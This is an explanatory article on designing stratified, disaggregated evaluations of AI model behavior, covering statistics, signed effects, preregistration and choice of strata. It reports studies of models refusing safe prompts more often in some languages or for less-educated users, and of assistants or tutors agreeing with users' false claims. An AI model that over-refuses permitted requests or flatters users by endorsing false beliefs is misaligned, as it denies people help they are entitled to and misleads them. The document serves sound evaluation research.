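# Designing Stratified and Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Model Behavior

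## What a disaggregated evaluation is and what an average hides

Developers and outside researchers evaluate an AI model's behavior by giving it test items, scoring each response, and usually averaging the scores into one number, such as the share of correct answers. A disaggregated evaluation also reports the result separately for each kind of situation in the test set. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines the practice for groups of people, such as those based on race and gender. For a language model, the kinds of situation can also be subjects, languages or levels of risk.

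A stratum is one category of situations with its own result, such as Swahili prompts or high-stakes questions. Language and stakes are attributes. Each attribute divides the same items differently, so an item belongs to both a language stratum and a stakes stratum. A cell is a combination of strata from different attributes, such as high-stakes questions from laypeople in Swahili. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared how eleven language models classified two variants of the same emergency, and treated each combination of model, scenario and language as a cell.

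That audit tested whether the difference between the two variants was nonzero in each cell. Such a difference is a signed effect if its sign means the same thing in every stratum. The audit also averaged the absolute values of the differences to compare religious appearance, gender and race. This average measures how strongly the models react to a demographic cue, but not in which direction.

Any such result comes from a sample of possible items, and a different sample would have given a slightly different number. The standard error is the typical distance, due to sampling, between an estimate and the true value. For an average over n independent items, it equals σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores, so halving the standard error takes four times as many items. As a rule of thumb, sampling alone seldom produces an estimate more than two standard errors from the true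 value.

### Stratifying the sample and disaggregating the results

Stratified sampling means deciding, before collecting any data, how many items to draw from each stratum. Disaggregating happens later, during analysis, when someone computes and publishes a result for each stratum. People often do both, but either can be done without the other.

The usual reason to stratify without disaggregating is precision. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) sets out the argument. If strata have different means, the variance of the item scores splits into two parts:

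σ² = Σ (share of stratum × variance inside it) + Σ (share of stratum × squared distance of its mean from the overall mean)

A simple random sample will by chance include too many items from one stratum and too few from another, and the final term is the variance this adds. Sampling every stratum in its exact proportion removes that term. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) used stratification to estimate a single mean, the average score of a large collection of student essays, of which people scored 7,798 by hand and a language model scored the rest. Dividing the essays into strata and allocating the hand-scoring optimally cut the variance by 26% compared with simple random sampling. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests 304 models in Chinese, likewise samples more heavily where a model's results vary most. It does this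 to estimate one global score at 70% lower cost, though it also reports the separate capabilities.

Disaggregating without stratifying means sorting items into groups after the sample is drawn. Survey statisticians call such a group a "domain", a usage unrelated to subject domains such as health or law. The university lecture *Domain Estimation* stresses that the number of sampled items in such a group is random. The textbook chapter *Sampling for estimating parameters of domains* uses 200 random locations in the eastern Amazon to estimate the plant mass of 16 ecological regions. Two regions received no locations, and three others received only one, which yields an estimate but no standard error. Similarly, if 1% of an assistant's logged conversations are in Swahili, an evaluator who draws 2,400 at random should expect about 24 in Swahili, and no later analysis can increase that number.

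### The overall score as a weighted sum

If the strata do not overlap and together cover every item, then

overall = Σ (weight × stratum result)

where each weight is the stratum's share of the whole and the weights add up to 1. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the same identity for human opinions and warn that it fails for overlapping groups. One can therefore sum over languages, or over subjects, but not over both lists at once. The weights are a decision in their own right: Fang and colleagues describe a model that ranks 8th under balanced weights and 32nd under professional ones.

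The formula shows how the total can mislead. Suppose one stratum's result changes by some amount while the others stay put. The total changes by that amount times the stratum's weight, which for a small stratum is very little. This is dilution. Barocas and colleagues illustrate it with a test set of 100 items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every A item right and every B item wrong:

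0.90 × 100% + 0.10 × 0% = 90%

Suppose a system gets every item from group A right and every item from group B wrong, and group B makes up 10% of the items. A reader who sees only "90% accurate" cannot tell this system from one that errs on a tenth of the items in both groups. If the developers fixed half of the failures, accuracy for group B would rise from 0 to 50%, but overall accuracy would rise only from 90 to 95%.

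Dilution occurs in published results. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) measured the bias of Dutch language models toward LGBTQ+ identities on a scale where 50% is neutral. The model with the lowest usage-weighted average scored 90.46% for transgender identity. An average can also overstate a model's ability when its strong subjects make up most of a benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 language-model benchmarks and found that uneven ones were more likely to overstate broad competence, and that pruning their overrepresented parts changed the scores substantially.

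Cancellation needs effects of opposite sign. In two strata with equal weights, effects of +20 and −20 points total zero, and so do effects of +2 and −2. Dilution can hide a failure only in a stratum with a small weight, but cancellation can completely hide large effects in large strata. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example in which 80% of people in one group prefer option A, 20% in another group of equal size do, and a model swaps the two figures. Its predicted average of 50% is exactly right, although it is off by 60 points for each group. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports a similar effect in practice. Shrinking a model raised its preference for stereotypes by about 6 points for men and lowered it by about 4 for women, with almost no change overall.

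Collecting more data with the same mix of strata does not help here. It shrinks the standard error of the total, so the evaluator becomes more certain of a number close to zero.

### Why direction matters when one model serves many settings

When a company deploys one model everywhere, the effects of a tendency accumulate if it has the same direction in each setting. On six workplace topics, *BiasLab* (2026) found preferences that had the same direction in all twelve languages and varied only in size. An average over those languages therefore gives the correct direction for each one.

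Opposite effects offset each other in an average, and whether a small average means a small problem depends on who receives the average. *CoEval* (2026) used a panel of judge models, which are language models that score other models' answers. Some judges gave longer answers lower scores (for one, the correlation between length and score was −0.177), and others gave them higher scores (+0.234 for another). For the panel's averaged score, the correlation was +0.010, indistinguishable from zero. The cancellation is useful there because every answer receives the averaged score. But each user of a deployed assistant gets one response in one setting. If the assistant confirms someone's false belief about a medicine, its strictness with programmers does not help that person.

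### Where the practice comes from

Medicine dealt with the problem first. The *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993* (1993) required the main US funder of medical research to ensure that clinical trials were designed to support a valid analysis of whether a treatment affects women or members of minority groups differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a reporting requirement after finding that about half of drug applications did not include consistent analyses of existing data for differences between groups. Its *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998) requires companies to present safety and effectiveness data by gender, age and race, but not to recruit any particular number of patients from a group. One commenter on the draft called it "relatively meaningless" because a company with no relevant data would have nothing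 to report.

In AI the best-known case is a test of face-analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to balance gender and skin type, and ran them through commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Overall accuracy lay between 87.9% and 93.7%. For darker-skinned women the error rate was 20.8% to 34.7%, and for lighter-skinned men it never exceeded 0.8%. Microsoft's overall error of 6.3% is the weighted sum of four cells, which are, in order, darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men:

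0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3

Splitting the results by one attribute at a time would have exposed only part of the failure. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, compared with 20.8% for people who were both. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the study had prompted all three companies to address the disparities.

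The term "disaggregated evaluation" appeared at about the same time. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) listed it as a keyword in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, where they proposed that every released model come with a short document giving its results for single factors and for combinations of factors. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead credits the 2021 article by Barocas and colleagues with introducing the term. The 2021 article added an account of the choices behind such an evaluation, from its goal to its data. Those choices matter because separate results can mislead too. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally score differently across groups whose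 data differ.

### An invented example

Evaluators might test whether an assistant sides with its user by writing 2,400 items, each built around one false claim and each in two versions. In one version the user asserts the claim; in the other a third party does, such as a colleague the user quotes. The evaluators record whether the assistant endorses the claim. The signed effect is the endorsement rate when the user asserts the claim minus the rate when the third party does. A positive effect means the assistant is more lenient toward the user than toward the third party.

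The items cover four domains (health, law, money and coding), three languages (English, Spanish and Swahili), two types of user (layperson and professional) and two levels of stakes (low and high). That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 cells, and the evaluators write 50 items for each, so every domain has 600. In 80% of the items the assistant gives both versions the same verdict, and these items add nothing to the effect. The other 20% decide it:

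| Domain | Items | Endorsed only when the user asserts it | Endorsed only when a third party asserts it | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 600 | 78 | 42 | +6 |
| Law | 600 | 72 | 48 | +4 |
| Money | 600 | 75 | 45 | +5 |
| Coding | 600 | 45 | 75 | −5 |
| All | 2,400 | 270 | 210 | +2.5 |

To calculate the standard error, we score each item +1 if only the first version got an endorsement, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if both or neither did. In health, the variance of these scores is 0.20 − 0.06² ≈ 0.196, so the standard error is √(0.196/600) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The standard errors in the other domains are almost the same. The overall effect is calculated from four times as many items, so its standard error is half as large, about 0.9 points.

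An evaluator who reported only the total would write that the assistant sides with its users slightly, by 2.5 points, a result nearly three standard errors from zero. That total describes none of the four domains well. In three of them the effect is about twice as large, and in coding the assistant is harder on the user than on the absent colleague. The total also depends on the equal split of items across domains. If coding made up half of the items and the other domains shared the rest equally, the same four effects would average to exactly zero.

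The total dilutes an effect confined to one cell. Each cell has a weight of 1/48, so a 40-point effect found only in high-stakes health questions from Swahili-speaking laypeople would move the total by 0.8 points, less than its standard error. The evaluators stratify the sample to guarantee 50 items in every cell, but this does little for the precision of the total. Domain effects differ by a few points, while single items differ by as much as 200 (from −100 to +100), so the variance between domains is only about 1% of the overall variance.

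Now suppose that users make a million false claims to the assistant in each domain. Compared with the same claims from third parties, it endorses 60,000 more in health, 40,000 more in law and 50,000 more in money, but 50,000 fewer in coding. That is a net 100,000 extra endorsements in four million. If the effect in coding were +5, the total would be 200,000, but the assistant would still confirm the same number of users' false beliefs about their health.

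## Fixing the question and a measure whose sign means the same everywhere

Before evaluators choose strata, they have to decide what claim the results should support and which number would support it. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance and aim at conclusive evidence, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns worth testing later. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for everything else that could affect the score. Otherwise, a difference between strata may come from something correlated with them. For example, a US government test of face-recognition systems found they missed more matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but the time between the two photographs also differed between the groups. Barocas and colleagues think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best understood as exploratory.

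The invented evaluation could be exploratory or confirmatory. Suppose the evaluators expected the assistant to side with its users everywhere, calculated the four domain effects and then noticed that the one for coding was negative. This finding is exploratory, however small its standard error, because they would have reported a negative effect in law or in Swahili just as readily. To confirm it, they would write down the hypothesis that the effect in coding is negative, create new coding items and rerun the test.

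### Level, gap and effect

A level is the score of one stratum under one condition, such as how often the assistant endorses false health claims that users assert. A gap is the difference between the levels of two strata. An effect is how much changing one feature shifts a stratum's level.

In the invented example, the levels, unlike the effects, also depend on how many items the assistant endorsed in both versions. Suppose there were 42 of these in health, 48 in law, 45 in money and 195 in coding:

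| Domain | Endorsed when the user asserts it | Endorsed when a third party asserts it | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20% | 14% | +6 |
| Law | 20% | 16% | +4 |
| Money | 20% | 15% | +5 |
| Coding | 40% | 45% | −5 |

Coding is the worst domain by level, since the assistant confirms 40% of users' false claims there, and the gap between coding and health is 20 points. Yet coding is the only domain with a negative effect. Its level is high because the assistant endorses many false claims about code, whoever makes them. Health, law and money have the same level for users, so the gaps between them are zero, but their effects differ.

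A gap compares different items, so the 20 points could arise because the assistant knows less about code or because the evaluators happened to write subtler errors for that domain. An effect compares two versions of the same item, so any difficulty that affects both equally cancels out. Pairing also improves precision here. With different health claims in the two conditions, the standard error of the health effect would be about 2.2 points instead of 1.8.

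Which of the three quantities to use depends on the question. Measuring how many users leave with a false belief confirmed requires the level. *Gender Shades* reported gaps because it examined whether the software served some people worse than others. Testing whether an assistant's verdict depends on who is speaking requires the effect.

### Coding the score by what the model does

For a signed effect, the two versions of an item should differ in only one feature. The reference condition, which is the version whose score is subtracted, has to be the same in every stratum. If the people testing health subtracted the third party's rate from the user's, and the people testing coding did the opposite, both could report a positive effect when the user's rate was higher in health and lower in coding.

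Researchers have built tests of this kind for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) presents the same opinion in the first person and in the third person (for example, as the view of "a professor of computer science") and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses Syco-Bench, a benchmark that includes a test of how much a model favors the user's idea over someone else's. A positive score means the model favors the user.

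The score also needs to show the direction of a model's errors, which accuracy does not. In the invented test every claim is false, so endorsing a claim is always an error. Suppose instead that half of the claims were true, and that the assistant endorsed any claim 10 points more often when the user asserted it. Its accuracy would rise by 10 points on the true claims and fall by 10 on the false ones, so overall accuracy would not change even though the assistant sides with the user throughout. The endorsement rate would show the shift, because it would rise by 10 points on both kinds of claim. Evaluators still need to record which claims are true. For its sycophancy test SycoDrift, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels every user claim for validity and stakes, so that the grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting.

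*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions. It counted every "yes", whether or not the answer was correct, and inverted the answers when a prompt asked whether the model disagreed, so that a higher count always meant more agreement. In most cases the models were biased toward the word "no", whether it expressed agreement or disagreement, though no clear pattern appeared in German or Polish. An accuracy score would have risen for some models and fallen for others because of this same bias, depending on which kind of error each model had mostly made under the neutral prompt.

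Reporting the two parts of a net effect also helps. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tests how a model's decision changes when it is given a person's identity, and reports the share of decisions that shift in the person's favor, the share that shift against them, and the difference. In the invented example, the health effect of +6 points is the 13% of items that favor the user minus the 7% that favor the third party. An assistant that favored the user in 6% of items and never favored the third party would have the same net effect but behave much more predictably.

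### A case where the coding decides the sign

*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether 12 language models apply three values (honesty, autonomy and confidentiality) as professional codes require in medicine, law, finance and national security. The correct action for each scenario came from a set of 24 professional and regulatory documents. The experiment on stakes used 18 basic scenarios, each in eight versions that varied whether the stakes were low or high, whether the model decided or advised, and whether the text named the profession or left it implicit. Each model answered all 144 scenarios ten times. Three judge models scored each response 1 if the recommended action matched the professional rule, 0.5 if it matched partly and 0 if it did not, and the final score was the median of the three.

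In the invented example, stakes are an attribute that sorts items into strata, but in this experiment they are what differs between versions of the same item. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote the low-stakes and high-stakes versions so that the same rule applies to both. A model that always followed the rules would therefore show no effect of stakes.

The models acted appropriately in 93.7% of cases at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes, a pooled effect of +10.3 points. Naming the profession changed the score by 1.0 point, and the model's role changed it by 0.9. Crossing the 12 models with four domains and three values gives 144 cells (unrelated to the 144 scenarios). In 43 of these cells, the two stakes levels differed by more than 20 points. Models did better at high stakes in 38 of the 43 and at low stakes in the other 5. The median difference over all 144 cells was close to zero, so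 the pooled effect comes largely from a minority of cells with very large effects.

In the medical scenarios, the sign of the effect of higher stakes depended on the value being tested. On honesty, Llama 3.1 70B acted appropriately in 100% of high-stakes cases but only 8.8% of low-stakes ones. On confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that both results fit a single tendency to disclose more when more seems to be at stake. This raises honesty scores and lowers confidentiality scores, because the appropriate action is to tell the patient something in the honesty scenarios and to keep something private in the confidentiality scenarios.

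They state this without recalculating the scores, but their figures allow a rough conversion for two models with large effects on both values. The conversion counts every breach of the confidentiality rule as a disclosure and a partly appropriate response as half a disclosure.

| Model and value (medicine) | Appropriate, low → high stakes | Effect (points) | Discloses, low → high stakes | Effect (points) |
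|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A, honesty | 18% → 97% | +79 | 18% → 97% | +79 |
| Command A, confidentiality | 96% → 54% | −42 | 4% → 46% | +42 |
| Gemma 2 27B, honesty | 35% → 100% | +65 | 35% → 100% | +65 |
| Gemma 2 27B, confidentiality | 100% → 74% | −26 | 0% → 26% | +26 |

Averaging Command A's two effects gives roughly +19 points when its answers are scored for appropriateness and +61 when the same answers are scored for disclosure. The appropriateness effects partly cancel because a plus sign means "told the patient more" in one row and "told others less" in the next.

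A disclosure score cannot replace an appropriateness score, though. A model that told everyone everything would show no effect of stakes on disclosure, but it would break every confidence. The autonomy scenarios mostly concern who gets to decide, so a disclosure score does not fit them. Evaluators need appropriateness to know whether the model acted correctly, and disclosure to know whether higher stakes made it disclose more or less. This matters for fixing the model, because a developer who saw only the low-stakes honesty failures might train it to disclose more in general, which would make the high-stakes breaches of confidentiality worse.

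One result goes against the tendency to disclose more at high stakes. For confidential national security information that belonged to an institution, such as classified material, the panel of judges rated 88.2% of high-stakes responses appropriate and 9.9% of low-stakes ones. The models apparently disclosed far more when little was at stake. But one of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave 75.0% and 75.6%, almost no difference, while the other two found differences of 74 and 96 points. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore treat this finding only as illustrative. The pooled effect is much more consistent, between 9.2 and 11.3 points whichever judge is used alone. A later section covers judges' errors.

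The results for single cells also rest on few scenarios. There are 18 basic scenarios for 12 combinations of domain and value, an average of 1.5 each, and asking a model the same question ten times does not add a new scenario. The medical honesty result may reflect one kind of omitted information more than honesty in medicine. The pooled effect is again more robust, staying between 7.1 and 12.3 points when any one of the 18 basic scenarios is left out.

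### Prompt format and the direction of a finding

Even a well-defined score can change sign with the layout of the prompt. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the questions of BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, in 22 formats. The formats combined 11 ways of presenting the answer options with two orders of response, answer first or reasons first. They ran each format five times and averaged the results. The BBQ score runs from −1 to +1, and is positive when a model's answers lean toward the stereotype and negative when they lean against it.

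On questions about physical appearance whose text contains the answer, the model GLM 4.7 Flash scored +0.122 in one format and −0.002 in another. On sexual orientation, it scored −0.145 and +0.005. Tang and colleagues found such sign changes in most of the models they tested. Depending on the format, an evaluator who used only one could have reported a bias in one direction, a slight bias in the other, or no bias.

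In these reversals, where the two listed scores have opposite signs, the smaller score is at most 0.012 from zero. The model therefore looks biased in one format and nearly neutral in the other, rather than biased in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues list only the largest and smallest absolute scores for each category, so a format they don't list may have produced a clearer reversal. They also calculate that format accounts for most of the variance in scores, with medians from 54% to 91% depending on the measure. But the rest of that variance comes only from repeating identical prompts, so if repetition changes scores very little, format can account for 90% of the variance even when it changes them little too.

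*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) reports larger reversals. It compares BBQ questions with a negative tone (who is bad at something) with questions in a neutral or positive tone (who is good at it), using texts that leave the answer open. For disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored +28.1 on the negative questions and −13.3 on the others, on a scale from −100 to +100. This may be because the model tends to name the disabled person whatever the question, which would follow the stereotype when the question is negative and contradict it when the question is positive. If so, the bias score changes sign while the behavior stays the same, much as appropriateness did in medicine. To prevent this in another benchmark, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, Lim and colleagues counted "no" as favorable when they reversed a question so that "yes" became the unfavorable answer.

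Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, made minimal changes to prompts from earlier studies of gender bias and found that the measured bias often shifted or reversed. Prompts that looked like a test of gender bias made models choose "they" more often and "he" less often. But the direction of a finding does not always depend on wording. *Moral Safety in LLMs* repeated part of its test with six models and three other phrasings of its main question, and concluded that the original wording did not explain the imbalance between favorable and unfavorable shifts.

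Some apparent sensitivity to wording is also randomness. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared rewordings with exact repetitions on 320 combinations of model and statement. The yes-or-no answer changed at least once in 10.5% of the combinations on average across three wordings of a question, and in 6.25% across three identical prompts. Evaluators who want to know whether format matters therefore need repeated runs of the same prompt as a baseline. If equivalent formats still give effects of opposite sign, evaluators can't conclude which direction the effect goes, and they should report the effect for each format.

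### What to write down before the first run

These choices let evaluators pick the version with the most striking result, even unintentionally. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the question, the treatment of outliers and two features of the anchor. Each version was defensible on its own, but the results ranged from reverse anchoring to stronger anchoring than is typical in people.

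The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test, the version and instructions of any judge model, and how many prompts they tried in pilot runs. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, add that a plan should state the expected direction of the effect, give the outcome as a formula over valid responses, and define which responses are invalid.

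The rule for invalid responses can determine the sign of an effect. In the invented example, the assistant endorsed 75 coding claims only when a third party asserted them. Suppose that in 40 of these cases it responded to the user's version by asking to see the code first, rather than rejecting the claim. If the evaluators count a request for more information as "did not endorse", the coding effect is −5 points. If they discard those 40 items as invalid, 560 items remain. Of these, the assistant endorsed 45 only when the user asserted them and 35 only when the third party did, so the effect is +1.8 points. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluators have to choose one before they know which result it gives. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), a comparison of software tools, keeps every failed call in the denominator so that failing on hard tasks cannot improve a tool's score.

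For the invented evaluation, the plan would name the effect within each domain as the main result, the third-party version as the reference, and the item as the unit of analysis. It would list the prompt formats and say what happens if they disagree. It would also set an equivalence margin, the size below which an effect counts as negligible, and declare which comparisons belong to the family of tests. The evaluators can still report anything else they notice as exploratory. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models handle numbers, labels each analysis in this way. It set a threshold of 8.25 points for one preregistered test and reported the result as unclear when the gain was 6.4. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a speech-recognition study, adds a check after the run that the intended difference between conditions reached the system.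 In the invented evaluation, a software error that sent the third-party version twice would produce an effect near zero in every domain.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it so easy to search for a version that works. But it also lets researchers run the whole experiment privately and then register the version they liked. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues propose running the registered analysis on the first suitable model released after the plan. They tested this on two tasks with known answers, using prompts and settings that had produced a false result on one model. The false result did not reappear on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. This method protects claims about language models in general. Evaluators judging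 one particular assistant cannot substitute a later model, but they can hold back a set of items that nobody runs on the assistant until the plan is public.

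## Choosing the strata: domain, language, user type and stakes

A preregistered plan has to name the strata, so evaluators choose them before they see any results. They can start by listing every attribute of the assistant's use that might matter, such as the subject, the language, the user's expertise, what depends on the answer, the length of the conversation and the time of day. The list soon becomes too long to test. Four questions help to shorten it:

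1. Is there a reason to expect the effect to differ in size or sign? An earlier test can supply one, and so can knowledge of the training. A developer who trained an assistant to find faults in code has reason to expect less leniency there.
2. Does one of the strata contain much of the use, or could a failure in it do serious harm? Many evaluations focus on groups that are already disadvantaged because, as Barocas and colleagues note, a disparity may compound an existing injustice.
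3. Can the evaluators set the attribute in a prompt or observe it in logs? They can write high stakes into a question, but a log rarely shows how much schooling a user had.
4. Would anyone decide differently depending on the result?

Evaluators should drop any attribute that they can neither set nor observe, or that no decision depends on. The questions about expected differences and about use or harm leave more room for judgment, because a serious enough failure deserves a stratum even if nobody can say in advance why it would occur. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) likewise recommends that researchers define subgroups before validation, based on the decision at hand rather than the data.

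All four attributes of the invented evaluation pass the test. Depending on the results, the company could add a warning to health answers, delay its launch in Swahili, offer professionals a separate version or send high-stakes questions to a stricter model. Time of day fails because nobody expects it to affect the results, and the company wouldn't switch the assistant off at night even if it did.

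Sometimes developers can't make the decision without strata. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, chose among 55 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The prompt with the best average can still lead to poor answers for people who phrase questions in a particular way. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a weighted mix of prompts that maximized the worst group's result while keeping the average almost unchanged. In all ten combinations of model and subject, the mix improved the weakest quarter of the results more than any method that picked a single prompt.

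### What each attribute costs

Every attribute multiplies the number of cells. With 2,400 items, the invented evaluation would look like this as the evaluators add attributes:

| Attributes crossed | Cells | Items per cell | Standard error of one cell's effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4 | 600 | 1.8 |
| … and language | 12 | 200 | 3.2 |
| … and user type | 24 | 100 | 4.5 |
| … and stakes | 48 | 50 | 6.3 |
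| … and app or programming interface | 96 | 25 | 8.9 |
| … and one turn or several | 192 | 12.5 | 12.6 |

Once there are 48 cells, the standard error of a single cell is larger than an effect of 5 points. The evaluators would have to write 9,600 items to keep 50 in each of 192 cells.

Crossing attributes makes the cells smaller but doesn't change the size of the main strata. Each domain has 600 items in every row of the table, so the health effect keeps its standard error of 1.8 points. Evaluators can therefore balance the items over many attributes, provided they don't expect to interpret every cell. Finer categories, however, do shrink the strata. If evaluators split each domain in two, each half has 300 items and the standard error rises to 2.6 points.

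Some attributes can be tested by rephrasing the same questions, which adds runs but requires no new questions. Xu and colleagues wrote 60 questions about consumer finance and phrased each in 24 ways, producing 1,440 prompts. The versions combine two languages, high or low financial literacy, high or low assets, and three types of question (direct, confused or based on a false assumption). Every group contains the same 60 questions, so the groups are comparable, but the results may not hold for other topics in finance.

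### Domain

Evaluators can't vary the domain while keeping the question the same. A claim about drug doses has no equivalent in contract law, so each domain needs its own items. Even with paired versions, the size of an effect can depend on how plausible a domain's false claims are.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in six school subjects. In each dialogue, a student stated a misconception, the tutor responded, and the student pushed back by using technical jargon from the wrong context, appealing to an authority ("my notes say I'm right"), or pleading not to be told they were wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci recorded whether the tutor's second response validated the misconception. Two judge models labelled the responses, and people settled their disagreements.

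Across both tutors, the rate was 17.5% in chemistry, 16.9% in economics and 10.4% in biology. Each figure comes from about 756 responses. If those responses were independent, the gap between chemistry and biology would be about four standard errors. But each subject had only 42 misconceptions, each of which appeared in nine versions for each tutor, and most failures came from a few of them. If all responses to the same misconception had the same outcome, the gap of 7 points would be slightly smaller than its standard error. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two extremes, so the ranking is weak evidence about the subjects themselves.

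The differences between kinds of pressure are larger. The two tutors had nearly the same overall rate, 14.2% for GPT-5.2 and 14.0% for Claude, but GPT-5.2 gave in to pleading in 18.1% of cases and to jargon in 7.7%, while Claude gave in to pleading in 8.9% and to jargon in 17.9%. The rates were even higher in some subjects. Claude validated 30.2% of chemistry misconceptions when the student used jargon, and GPT-5.2 validated 28.6% of economics misconceptions when the student pleaded. A developer who divided the results by subject alone would look for a problem with chemistry, when Claude's problem is that it gives in to jargon, especially in chemistry.

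The student's confidence was a less useful attribute to vary. Kasneci and Kasneci used three levels of it, which tripled the number of dialogues. GPT-5.2 gave in to appeals to authority at nearly the same rate across the three levels (17.1%, 17.1% and 16.3%). Confidence mattered mainly for Claude's responses to jargon. Claude gave in to hesitant students 27.0% of the time, and to students at the two more confident levels 12.3% and 14.3% of the time.

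Narrow domains can reveal problems that broad ones hide, but they may leave many prompts uncovered. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, sorted real ChatGPT prompts into nine domains and 66 tasks, and tested whether responses changed with the user's name. For random English prompts, fewer than 0.1% of response pairs contained a harmful gender stereotype. On the single task "write a story", the rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2%. The nine broad domains would have diluted that figure with other kinds of writing, but the 66 tasks covered only about a third of the prompts.

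A sensible rule is to split a domain when the developer would treat the parts differently and the evaluators can get enough items for each part. The evaluators also need a stratum for items that fit no other domain, and a rule for assigning each item to only one domain when it fits two. For example, a question about whether an insurer must pay for a treatment could fit under both law and medicine.

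### Language

A result "for Swahili" could describe prompts written in standard Swahili, prompts written in a regional variety or mixed with English, users who live in Kenya but write in English, or questions about local matters such as Tanzanian inheritance law. These attributes often occur together in real use, but an evaluator can vary them separately, and a model's behavior may change with only one of them.

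*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages and ran two models on the same items in each, so that only the language varied. One set contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4% of the safe prompts in English and between 13.0% (Chinese) and 23.7% (Bengali) in the other languages. All 11 differences from English were statistically significant.

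Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. Its refusal rate on safe prompts did not differ significantly from English in any other language, but it refused only 69.5% of unsafe prompts in Turkish, compared with 97.5% in English. A developer who averaged the two models, or who combined both kinds of prompt into one safety score, could miss both failures. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants. But they show that one model can do worse outside English by refusing too often and another by refusing too rarely.

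A good translation keeps the question the same (the next section covers translation quality), so it can't show how a model handles the questions that Bengali speakers actually ask. In the invented evaluation, this matters most in law. If the evaluators translate a false claim about American law into Swahili, they can attribute a change in the effect to the language. If they write a new claim about Tanzanian law, the item is closer to real use, but a change could come from the language or from the assistant's knowledge of Tanzania. Since the company wants to know whether to launch in Swahili, it also needs items about local law, which it should keep in a separate stratum from the translated ones.

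Dialect needs its own treatment because it is part of the wording of a request. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Spanish influenced by Guaraní, an indigenous language of South America. Two versions of a request in different dialects can't match word for word. Evaluators can only try to ensure that both ask for the same thing, and some doubt about that will remain.

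### User type

There are four main ways to test whether a model treats users differently. The prompt can state who the user is, include a name, imitate a way of writing, or come from real users. Two studies from 2024 used different methods and gave very different impressions.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short user biography before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was both less educated and a non-native speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other two models refused slightly less often for these users than when there was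 no biography. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that these model-written biographies caricature the users and may exaggerate the results.

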